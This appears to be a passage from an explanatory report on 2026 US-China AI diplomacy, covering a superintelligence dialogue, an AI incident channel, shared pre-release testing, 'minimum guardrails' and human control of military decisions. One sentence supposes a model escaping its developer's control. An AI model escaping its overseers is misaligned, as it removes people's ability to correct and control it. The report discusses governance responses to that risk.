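When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue. The two names are closer in meaning than they look, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But a treaty on superintelligence will have to define the term.

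Bessent said before the next summit that the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could be useful if a model escaped its developer's control. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

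Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said they had also agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

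An incident channel and limits on military use resemble the hotlines and joint declarations that begin the gradual path MIRI describes. Inspections and limits on training would come much later. The United States is still tightening its chip controls, and Bessent has given no sign that it would trade them for a slower pace. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to be a major subject.
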